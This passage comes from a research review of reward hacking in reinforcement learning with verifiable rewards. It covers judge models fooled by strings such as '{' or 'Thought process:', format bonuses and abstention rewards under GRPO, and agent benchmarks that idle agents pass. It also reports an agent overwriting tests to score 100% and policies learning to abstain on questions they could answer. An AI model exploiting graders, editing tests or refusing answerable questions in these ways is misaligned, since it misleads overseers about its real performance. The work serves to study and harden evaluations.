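The judge trained with added cut-off answers accepted 0.1% of the worthless answers, compared with 12.6% for the untouched Qwen2.5-7B. It kept its accuracy on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.90 against human graders. Another judge in the study, Multi-sub RM, started from the same model and learned from the original 160,000 examples alone. It accepted 1.1% of the worthless answers, with a worst case of 11.5%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on graded responses. Adding the cut-off answers removed most of the remaining false acceptances.

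They were much less effective against unfamiliar strings. *AdvJudge-Zero* describes an automatic search for short, natural-looking strings that models are likely to write. The table gives the percentage of problems on which at least one string passed.

| Collection | Multi-sub RM, new strings | Master-RM-7B, new strings | Master-RM-7B, the ten original strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
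| MATH | 10.77 | 9.63 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K | 9.18 | 8.86 | 0.00 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 2.48 | 2.33 | 0.02 |

Master-RM-7B is still far safer than the general-purpose judges, several of which failed on every problem in a collection. But on new strings it is only slightly safer than Multi-sub RM. The search also ran on other models, so a search run directly on Master-RM-7B might find more strings that it wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested this defence only on fixed strings, never as the reward in a training run.

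A similar defence has passed that test. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports fine-tuning Qwen3-30B to reject strings found by its search, then repeating the 20 training runs with the hardened judge. None of the repeat runs collapsed because of undeserved rewards, whereas eight of the original 20 had. Undeserved rewards for empty outputs fell by more than 99%, to 74, even though the search was designed to find short strings rather than blanks. However, two of the ten repeat runs on MATH still drifted towards very short answers, and the policy model was tiny by current standards.

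Training a judge to reject known exploits can make it more likely to accept others, depending on which strings are used. The researchers trained one version of Omni-Judge on the ten strings that had fooled other judges on the most problems, and another on ten strings of nine different kinds. The version trained on the varied set accepted at least one new string on 4% of problems. The version trained on the most successful strings did so on 98%, compared with 30% before any hardening. The researchers trained each version only once, and a second judge showed no such sensitivity, but the result is a good reason to rerun the probes after hardening, with strings that the judge has not seen.

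Models trained specifically to grade can also accept empty or generic answers. Lyu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a specialised grader, with the general model it was built from. The specialised grader was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the general model, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. xVerify-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems.

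One difference is that the resistant graders (xVerify, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B) output only a verdict, while the vulnerable ones write something else first. General-Verifier reasons, and Omni-Judge has to write down the student's final answer, which may lead it to invent one when there is none. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found about verifiers that reason before deciding. But outputting only a verdict doesn't fully explain the resistance, because Zhao and colleagues also asked the general-purpose judges for only a YES or NO, and Llama 3 70B still accepted four answers in five.

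### Taking the question out of the prompt

One remedy that needs no training is to remove the question from the judge's prompt, so that the judge sees only the response and the reference answer and can't solve the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues did this after noticing that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the problem, and compared the reference answer with its own result instead of with the response. If larger judges often do this, a correct reference answer leads to a YES whatever the response contains.

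For Qwen2.5-72B, the average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 51.4% to 4.9% on Multi-subject RLVR. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. That result is hard to reconcile with the explanation, since the judge accepted half of the worthless answers to questions it could not have solved. There must be another cause, possibly related to the longer, open-ended reference answers.

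Removing the question from the judge's prompt also does the most harm on open-ended questions, because the judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing it for mathematics and urge caution elsewhere.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt is not dependable even in mathematics. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B still accepted "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH problems. Lyu and colleagues tested the same model on their 471 problems with a prompt that omitted the question and explicitly told the judge to reject nonsense. It accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of them, compared with the 12.1% that Zhao and colleagues had measured on MATH. The prompt wording and the problems both differed, so it is unclear which caused the gap. The lone brace that fooled Qwen3.6 was also accepted when the prompt omitted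 the question. Anyone who adopts this remedy should retest the strings with the exact prompt they plan to use.

### Asking for reasoning and taking a vote

Zhao and colleagues asked each judge to think step by step, drew five verdicts and took the majority. The table gives the average acceptance rate in per cent, first for a single verdict without reasoning and then for the majority vote.

| Collection | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
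|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 85.6 → 42.5 |

The same procedure nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances on one dataset but increased them on the other two. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the safer general-purpose judges when it answers directly, became almost as bad as Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K. Since the researchers changed the prompt and the number of verdicts together, the results don't show how much each contributed. Voting can be expected to help only when the errors are partly independent. Even then, if a judge has an 80% chance of accepting a colon as the answer to some problem, the majority of five independent verdicts will accept it about 94% of the time.

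Different judges might make different mistakes, so a vote among them could correct some errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one method of combining judges that neutralised two of the ten strings. They also cite a study in which nine leading judges shared so many errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Neither group tested its panel as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Blocking the strings

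The simplest defence is a rule that rejects a blank, or any other known string, before it reaches the judge. This has no obvious drawback, since a blank is never a correct answer to these questions. But it doesn't change the judge, which may still accept bad answers that the rule doesn't cover.

Lyu and colleagues simulated this kind of patch in four training runs, each a repeat of an earlier run in which the policy had taken up a planted string. In two of them, they blocked the string that had taken over in the earlier run. A different string took over both times, and the block delayed the first takeover by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two runs, they blocked the string that the judge accepted most often. The policy had not been using that string, and the outcome did not change.

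Broader filters also struggle to block ordinary language. *AdvJudge-Zero* describes a strict filter that removed every string containing a special symbol, a verdict word or a phrase copied from the prompt. Omni-Judge's failure rate fell from 30.4% of problems to 1.4%, because most of the strings it had wrongly accepted had an odd format, but Qwen3-30B still failed on 94.5%. The word "Okay," was enough to get a YES on half to seven eighths of the problems, depending on the collection, and it would be unreasonable to ban that word from every answer.

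*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends checking answers with a program where possible and using judges, with adversarial probes, only for tasks that leave no alternative. But a program can be less accurate than a judge. On VerifyBench, the rule-based checker Math-Verify gave the right verdict on 67% of answers, while Qwen2.5-72B did so on 94%, even though it accepts a lone colon as a correct answer to most MATH problems.

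## What do constant and format-only answers earn from rule-based graders?

A rule-based grader extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it (for example, by removing spaces and turning "0.50" into "0.5") and compares it with the answer key. It contains no language model, so an output such as "Thought process:" gains nothing by resembling the start of a solution. A worthless output can still score if extraction, normalisation or comparison goes wrong. It can also score when all three work as designed, if one answer makes up much of the answer key or the reward includes points for layout.

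A grader's score depends on how it extracts the answer. Many mathematics graders read only the last \boxed{}, a typesetting command that puts a box around the final answer. Others fall back on a letter in the text, or look for a line such as "Answer: B". Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, ran extractors from several public code repositories on the same stored outputs from models before and after reinforcement learning. For the same pair of models, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains across extractors differed by a median of 15 percentage points.

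### Where a worthless answer gets through

The simplest fault is that an empty answer matches an empty key. Some graders build the key by running the extractor on a written reference solution. If that solution has no box, the extractor returns an empty string, and every response without a box then matches it. Normalisation can cause the same fault, because a rule that keeps only digits reduces both the key "north" and the answer "I give up" to an empty string.

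Substring matching can also reward blank and constant answers. The geography grader that accepted any text found inside the key also accepted a blank. Requiring the response to contain the key instead rejects blanks but accepts a reply that lists all the options.

A grader may also accept malformed text because of how it handles errors. Suppose its parser for mathematical expressions crashes on an unclosed bracket. The malformed answer passes if the error-handling code returns "correct", or replaces both the submitted answer and the reference answer with the same placeholder before comparing them. A blank answer might never trigger the crash, so testers need to try a malformed one as well.

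An empty response can satisfy some constraints. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. The documentation for UK Government BEIS's *IFEval*, a public implementation, lists 25 such instructions, including one that forbids commas. An empty response contains no commas, but it fails the strict check in IFEval's original code, which counts an instruction as followed only if some text remains after spaces and line breaks are stripped from the ends of the response. "OK" still passes the comma test, whatever the prompt asked for. A reward function that copied the comma test without the check for remaining text would reward empty responses too.

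### Why a small format bonus is not small

Many training recipes add a small reward for correct formatting. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a typical scheme, which gives 0.1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the right tags and a further 1 if the answer is correct.

Suppose the policy gets all eight attempts at a hard problem wrong, but four have the right tags and earn a format bonus of 0.1, while the other four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 for the tagged attempts and −1 for the others. If there were no bonus and four attempts had been correct, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, giving the same advantages. The update therefore favours wrong answers with the right tags as strongly as it would have favoured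 correct answers.

Cutting the bonus to 0.001 would make almost no difference. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The only exception comes from the tiny number that most implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

The bonus becomes small again as soon as one attempt succeeds:

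| Eight attempts, four with the right tags | Correct, tagged | Wrong, tagged | Wrong, untagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | – | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| One correct | +2.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

How much a format bonus matters depends on how often all the attempts in a group fail. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups; if it solves the problem 20% of the time, they all fail in 17%. The bonus can also matter when every attempt succeeds, because correctness doesn't vary there either. *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while Qwen2.5-7B trained with a reward for correctness alone. A format bonus would have been the only signal in those groups wherever the attempts differed in layout.

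Penalizing a missing format has the same effect as giving a bonus for the correct one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives −1/4 to a response with no code and 0 to code that fails to run, so in a group containing only these two kinds of failure, the broken code gets a positive advantage.

Length penalties cause a similar problem. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyses training in which wrong answers lose reward for each token. When every attempt is wrong, rewards differ only by length. As the attempts converge on similar lengths, the standard deviation used to normalize rewards shrinks, which magnifies the remaining differences. If this penalty were combined with a format bonus, correct tags with nothing between them would earn the highest reward on a problem the policy can't solve.

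From the format bonus alone, empty tags earn no more than a genuine but wrong answer in the same tags. They earn more only if they get the format right more reliably, perhaps because long attempts hit the token limit before the closing tag. So if a format-only probe earns 0.1 on every task, the hard tasks may be a problem, but the policy won't necessarily stop trying. Fixed rewards can still come to dominate a policy's behavior. *Learning to Present* (2026) reports an agent that ended up repeating one tool call, which always returned success and earned 0.01 each time.

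### The floor under a constant answer

A constant answer can earn reward even when the grader has no bugs. The best constant answer is the most common one in the answer key, and it is accepted on every task where it is correct. On four-option questions with a balanced key, always choosing the same letter scores 25%. If C is correct on 40% of the questions, always answering "C" scores 40%. On yes/no questions, always answering "yes" scores the percentage of questions whose correct answer is yes.

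A score below these figures is no evidence of skill. The figures also show when training will push a policy towards the constant answer. A policy that picks letters evenly at random earns 25% whatever the key. Always answering "C" also earns 25% on a balanced key, but it earns 40% on the lopsided one, so training can turn a guesser into a policy that always answers "C". This would raise accuracy by 15 points without the policy learning anything about the questions.

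A single constant-answer floor for a whole dataset can be too low, because a policy can tell question types apart and give each its own constant answer. Suppose half the questions are yes-or-no, with "yes" right on 60% of them, and the other half ask for a number, with "1" right on 10%. Answering "yes" to everything earns 30%. A policy that answers "yes" to the yes-or-no questions and "1" to the number questions earns 35% without being any more competent.

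### When "I don't know" pays best

Some trainers reward abstention to discourage models from making up facts. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If q is the chance of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which beats abstaining only when q is above one half. If a wrong answer scores −λ instead of −1, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

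Under this rule, always answering "I don't know" earns exactly 0. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test of factual knowledge on which that constant answer would have outscored at least 33 of more than 36 leading models, because they scored below zero under the same rule.

In training, the effect can be severe. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models with this reward on factual questions:

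| Model | Stage | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | before | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | after | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | before | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | after | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |

Qwen lost half its right answers, yet its average reward rose from −0.215 to +0.068. If it had kept all its right answers and abstained on the rest, as the trainers wanted, it would have earned 0.23. It instead learned to abstain even on questions it could answer correctly because, early on, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always has a positive advantage. With a batch size of 64, the policy soon abstained on every question, which made all rewards equal and stopped learning.

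Che and colleagues show that the habit of declining to answer can spread to questions the model knows. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. They then tested it on 500 new questions that it got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter model, answering collapsed just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers designed the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, so these runs provide little evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

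Changing the penalty for wrong answers may not help under GRPO. If seven of eight attempts abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues prove that once answers become rare, GRPO acts as if the penalty were 1, regardless of its set value.

Other results are milder. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Llama's loss in the table is also small. Starting accuracy probably explains part of the difference. *UCPO* (2026) shows mathematically that when right answers are rare, a fixed reward for expressing uncertainty dominates the update and then reinforces itself.

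### When rewarding format alone raised accuracy

The strongest evidence against treating every format reward as a danger comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 for any response containing a non-empty \boxed{}, right or wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 13.8 points from 49.4%. Training on correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. (A version of the abstract quoted by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu gives 16.4 points for the format reward.)

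A boxed zero would be accepted 100% of the time under this reward, but the policy did not collapse into writing boxed zeros. A full solution with a boxed answer also earns 1, so the bare box earns no more than the full solution. Once every response has a box, all the advantages are zero.

That explains why training did no harm, but not why accuracy rose. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run any. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. Within about 15 steps, the share with code reached roughly 90%. If each kind of solution had kept its old accuracy, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to 57.6%, which accounts for more than half of the reported gain. When the researchers also required that responses not contain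 the word "python", the format reward no longer raised accuracy.

The result depends heavily on the model. With format rewards, most models outside the Qwen family stayed flat or got worse. The format reward alone lowered the accuracy of OLMo2-7B-SFT, which did worse when it wrote code, but adding the ban on "python" produced a gain of 8.9 points instead.

Researchers still dispute why training with spurious rewards can help. Shao and colleagues argue in their revised abstract that GRPO's clipping amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such training brings out memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi report evidence for that view. When given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a model of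 how these rewards could help even without contaminated test data.

Part of an apparent gain can also come from the extractor. *Same Answer, New Box* tested four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. When a single extractor read both boxed and unboxed answers, 82% of the improvement measured with public extractors disappeared. The trained models had mostly learned to put their answers in boxes. This probably explains little of the MATH-500 gain, because the models already boxed nearly all their readable mathematics answers before training.

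Format rewards also seem to stop improving accuracy early in training. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a format-only reward improved accuracy as much as a correctness reward for about 15 steps, but accuracy with the format-only reward then barely changed, even after 100 steps. An early rise in benchmark accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the reward measures correctness.

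### Repairs

The most direct fix is to reward format only when the answer is correct. Eight wrong attempts then all earn zero, regardless of format. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, recommends this kind of condition when a policy exploits a reward with several parts. But a model that never produces the required format gets no signal to learn it, so it may first need some fine-tuning on formatted examples.

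Designers sometimes make the accuracy reward depend on format when they should make the format reward depend on accuracy. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a reward that counts accuracy only if the format is perfect, but gives credit for format whether or not the answer is correct. As described, empty tags in the right order would earn the full format reward. *REC-RL* (2026) adds 1 for format directly to the accuracy reward.

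Another option is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, which *Nautile-370M* (2026) uses. In the example of eight wrong attempts, this shrinks the advantages from ±1 to ±0.05, compared with ±0.5 when four of eight attempts are correct. The bonus still rewards wrong answers, but only in proportion to its size.

For the matching faults, the grader should check that neither the extracted answer nor the key is empty before comparing them. It should mark a missing answer or a parsing error as wrong, and log the error so that someone can check whether the answer was actually correct. Tasks with an empty key should be given a new key or removed, because otherwise no answer can pass.

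Abstention needs a different fix because always abstaining earns 0 by design. Gao and colleagues reward abstaining only when none of the policy's attempts at a question is right. With this rule and a two-stage training schedule, Qwen2.5-7B gave 26.3% correct answers instead of 11.9%. If every attempt in a group is "I don't know", the group still earns full reward on every question, so a tester has to submit that answer alongside real attempts. Che and colleagues instead make the policy answer every question and state its confidence, which they score against the result. The model abstains only after training, when its confidence is low.

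The trainer can easily fix an unbalanced answer key if it's possible to shuffle the options or choose equal numbers of questions with yes and no answers. Otherwise, the trainer can compute the constant-answer floor, the best score from always giving the same answer, for each kind of question and compare the policy's score with it. If always answering "C" scores 40%, a score of 42% is weak evidence that the policy can answer the questions. If the policy also answers "C" nine times in ten, it has probably learned that "C" is the most common answer.

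## When does an agent or program that does nothing pass?

Graders for agents often compare what the agent left behind, such as a database, folder or code repository, with what the task required, instead of reading a final answer. An agent that does nothing therefore passes whenever the starting state already satisfies the grader. Similarly, a program that ignores its input can pass if every test expects the same answer.

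### The airline agent that never replied

The idle agent that passed 38% of airline tasks was tested on τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer and the agent replies and uses tools that read or change the company's database. The grader checks only whether the final database matches the one that a reference list of actions produces, and whether the agent's messages contain any text the task requires. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product.

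If the agent should refuse a request and the task requires no particular text, an agent that returns immediately passes both checks and earns 1 × 1 = 1. Zhu and colleagues found that this idle agent passed only 6% of tasks in the retail half of the benchmark, where far fewer tasks are of this kind.

An agent that recites the whole database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones. Its extra passes over the do-nothing agent come from tasks whose required text is trivial, such as "4", or appears word for word in the database. The grader only searches the agent's messages for that text, so reciting the database satisfies it. The do-nothing agent exposes the weakness in the database check but not this one in the text check.

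τ-bench can also report the share of tasks that an agent passes on every one of k attempts, which penalises unreliable agents. An idle agent behaves identically each time, so it scores 38% for any k. A real agent's score falls as k grows, which makes the idle one look better the stricter the measure becomes.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 14 evaluations on the 50 airline tasks, each with a different model running in the same agent software. At least seven scored below the idle agent's 38%, even on single attempts. GPT-5 at medium effort passed 30% and o3 passed 20%. DeepSeek R1 passed 10%, or five tasks, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an idle agent passes. Since the grader checks little besides the database on those tasks, an agent that fails one has most likely changed a booking that should have stayed as it was.

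Higher scores are hard to interpret too. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the 50 tasks (54%), but that total doesn't show how many of them were among the 19 that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Depending on that number, it solved anywhere from 8 (26%) to 27 (87%) of the other 31 tasks.

The benchmark's designers could have found the problem by running the idle agent once before release, but hardly anyone did this at the time. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA included a score for what they would call a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

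Zhu and colleagues classify the flaw in two ways. In their main text, they treat a do-nothing agent's pass as a fault in the tasks, because an agent can succeed without knowing the airline's rules. In their detailed scoring, they give τ-bench full marks for its tasks and list the fault under grading. I suspect both labels fit, since one can repair the benchmark either by requiring more of the agent on refusal tasks or by changing the number of those tasks.

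### Zero checks, full marks

τ-bench's text check is an instance of a more general fault. The condition "every required phrase appears in the messages" is true when no phrase is required, because none is missing. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true, and programming languages follow the same rule. Python's all() function, which reports whether every item in a list is true, returns True for an empty list. Likewise, the product of an empty list of scores is 1.

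A test report without failures may mean that every test passed or that no test ran. Suppose a grader runs an agent's program through 12 tests and passes it if the log contains no failures. If the program crashes before the first test starts, the log holds no results, and the grader passes the program. An empty submission also passes if the testing software finds nothing to test.

To prevent this, the grader should keep a list of the 12 test names and require a pass for each, so that a missing result counts as a failure. Requiring "at least one pass" would also reject the empty log, but it would accept a program that failed 11 tests.

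Actively maintained benchmarks can contain empty checks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the major March 2026 release of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, scores 112 retail tasks on the database and a list of statements that a language model must confirm, but 72 of the lists are empty. Those tasks are effectively scored on the database alone. An idle agent still fails the database check when the task requires a change, so an empty list matters only when the right outcome is no change.

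### Do the airline tasks still reward silence?

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically written verifiers, ran several solutions of known quality, including an empty one, on each of 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 24 tasks, all in the airline domain, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an idle agent passes the database check. One of the 24 also requires some text, but the idle agent gets full marks on the other 23. The airline domain has 50 tasks, so the idle agent should score about 46% there, higher than the original 38%.

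Corrections to the answer keys may have contributed to the rise. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. It excludes some of the others because their keys break the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. Correcting such a key makes an unchanged database the right outcome, so an agent that does nothing passes one more task. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a later revision, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. For the tasks with ambiguous rules that it examined, every fix edited the customer's instructions or the reference actions. Edits like these can make a key more accurate, but they don't make the grader any better at detecting an agent that says nothing.

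τ²-bench already has the means to check more. Its grader can require particular tool calls, but the 24 tasks don't count them towards the reward. If they required the agent to look up the booking, silence would fail. However, an agent that always looked up the booking and then refused would still pass without having applied the policy, so the requirement would only replace one trivial strategy with a slightly longer one.

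A better fix is to pair each task that the agent should refuse with a similar one that it should carry out. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, pairs its tasks this way. An agent that always refuses passes every task in one half of the benchmark and none in the other, and an agent that always acts does the reverse. Both score zero on the benchmark's paired accuracy, which counts a pair only if the agent gets both tasks right.

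*AgentAbstain* also separates refusal from silence. When a task could change the environment, the agent passes the refusal version only if it leaves the environment unchanged and a language-model judge classes its behaviour as abstaining. The agent is supposed to explicitly refuse or ask for clarification, so silence should fail. However, the judge might still pass a silent agent, since some judges accept a blank answer to a mathematics problem.

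Pairing corrects the benchmark score, but it would not be enough in training. If the trainer rewards each task separately, always refusing still earns 0.5 on average. The trainer would have to reward a pair only when both attempts succeed, or reduce the share of tasks where refusing is correct.

*SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that monitor applications over long periods, sets that share in advance. Of its 100 tasks, 20 call for no operation. Automatic checks test whether any of the 42 tasks that require an action can be passed without it, and the designers regenerate those that can. This catches tasks such as a request to switch on a setting that is already on.

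### Empty replies on websites and desktops

WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, contains some questions that have no answer. Its answer key marks them "N/A", and a language model judges whether the agent's reply agrees. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepts an empty reply, and they reported that a do-nothing agent scores 4.4%. Almost any working policy would beat that on average, so training on such tasks is unlikely to produce a policy that always stays silent. But on the "N/A" questions, a policy that fails to find an answer would still score higher by saying nothing than by guessing.

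An agent can pass some of WebArena's other checks by listing everything on the page, the same weakness that reciting the database exposed in τ-bench. The judge is also lenient with ordinary mistakes. For example, it accepted 45 plus 8 minutes for a route when the answer key gave 63 minutes.

OSWorld sets tasks on a desktop computer, including some infeasible ones that an agent passes by declaring failure. An agent that declares failure immediately on every task passes all the infeasible ones, so its score equals their share of the benchmark. An agent that ends each episode without declaring failure gets no credit for these tasks, so a tester who ran only that agent would not discover that declaring failure every time earns points.

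OSWorld also shows why an idle agent's failure can be uninformative. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section had broken because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. An idle agent fails on a broken task, as it should, but so does an agent that does everything right. Only running a known correct solution can show whether the task is broken.

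### Tests that must fail first

Software repair benchmarks have a built-in test of the do-nothing case. SWE-bench pairs bug reports from GitHub with the fixes that developers accepted. Each task must have at least one test that fails on the old code and passes after the fix. An empty patch leaves the old code unchanged, so that test still fails and the patch gets no credit.

This works well against empty patches. Zhang and colleagues tested an empty patch three times on each of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human developers had screened. It failed every time on 138 tasks, but some verdicts changed between runs on the other two, both from the mathematics library sympy. Probes are worth repeating because a test that passes at random will sometimes pass an empty patch.

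But the requirement rejects little beyond patches that leave the fault untouched. Zhu and colleagues give an example from the plotting library seaborn, whose curve-fitting code mishandled missing values. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The test removed the same rows from both columns, so the lengths matched and the patch passed, although it fails when a value is missing from only one column. The tests must also be inaccessible to the agent. An agent that overwrote them scored 100% on another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, and a do-nothing run would not have revealed that.

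Researchers in automatic program repair found trivial solutions long before language models could write code. Their early systems tried edits to a faulty program until it passed its tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes how one of these systems, GenProg, repaired a sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it has no items out of order.

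*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches produced by GenProg and two similar systems. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality. The researchers also built Kali, a repair system that can only delete, and it produced at least as many correct patches as each of the earlier systems.

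A patch that deletes code passes when the failing test exercises that code and no other test needs it. An empty patch would not reveal this weakness because it leaves the original fault in place, so a Kali-style patch is a useful second probe for code tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a related gap in DeepSWE, whose hand-written tests they considered the strongest they examined. On 36 of 106 tasks, the reference patch still got full marks after they removed one block of its changes.

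### Running nothing and running the answer

Terminal-Bench gives an agent tasks to complete on a computer's command line, then runs tests on the files the agent leaves behind. Each task includes a reference script, called the oracle, that solves it. Harbor, a framework for running such tasks, lets testers swap one agent for another, so they can use the ordinary tests to grade an agent that runs the oracle or one that does nothing.

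Zhang and colleagues graded an oracle run and a do-nothing run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on a scientific offshoot, TB-Science. They started with 136 tasks and dropped those on which the oracle did not succeed. The do-nothing run failed on all 72 tasks that they kept. On Terminal-Bench alone, the oracle failed the tests on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10, and one environment did not build. Zhang and colleagues attribute these problems to their own set-up rather than to the benchmark. They would have learned nothing from a do-nothing run on those tasks, because a grader that fails the correct solution will usually fail an empty one as well.

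An oracle that works at release can also stop working later. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had gone through human review, checks by language models and exploit testing before its release. Within months, its issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. The repair team found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 43% of those, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website.

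Buchanan and colleagues used language models to look for defects, but cheaper models agreed poorly on which tasks had changed in this way (a kappa of 0.21 to 0.41), so the team relied on rerunning the oracle. A do-nothing run fails both before and after a website disappears, so it could not have replaced the oracle run.

Do-nothing runs are more informative when nobody has vetted the grader, such as when a language model has just written it. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.2 write verifiers for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks through seven general-purpose coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex. Depending on the coding agent, the verifiers rejected the do-nothing run on 64% to 94% of tasks. On some of the remaining tasks, the verifier returned no verdict, which counted as an error.

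Veritas, the researchers' own system, adds instructions about what evidence the verifier will see and what it must reject. Its verifiers rejected the do-nothing run on 97% of the tasks, and Claude Code's verifiers, with the same additions, rejected it on 100%. But Claude Code's verifiers also accepted the oracle on only 52% of tasks, so they may have rejected idle agents partly because they reject so many runs overall.

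All the systems in that comparison also had a safeguard that trainers could copy. After the model writes a verifier, an automatic probe tests it. If the verifier crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the model gets one chance to rewrite it. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes the probe.

### Programs that ignore their input

For code that computes something, the equivalent of an idle agent is a program that returns the same value for every input. Tests normally catch it because different inputs need different outputs. KernelBench tests kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, by comparing each one with a reference on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues point out that the correct output in some tasks is insensitive to those inputs.

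For example, a kernel that outputs only zeros passes a test of relu(x − 2) if the test draws x uniformly between 0 and 1. The relu function replaces every negative number with zero, and x − 2 is always negative in that range, so the correct output is always zero. The kernel would fail if the test included inputs above 2.

Better inputs don't help with their other example, mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into n positive shares:

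softmax(x)_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_n)).

The shares add up to 1, so their mean is 1/n for every possible x. A kernel that returns 1/n without reading its input is mathematically correct, but it skips all the work that the task should have tested. It will also be faster than any kernel that does the work. Since KernelBench measures speed as well as correctness, a reward based on it could score the constant above every real solution, so the designer has to change the task.

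A constant can also pass when the correct output varies only slightly. If the grader allows an error of up to ε, some constant passes whenever all the correct outputs lie within an interval of width 2ε. Suppose the task is to average a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the constant 0.5 will pass practically every time. A tester can find such tasks without writing a kernel, by running the reference on many inputs and measuring how much its outputs vary. In this example, drawing some inputs from a different range, such as 4 to 6, would make the constant fail.

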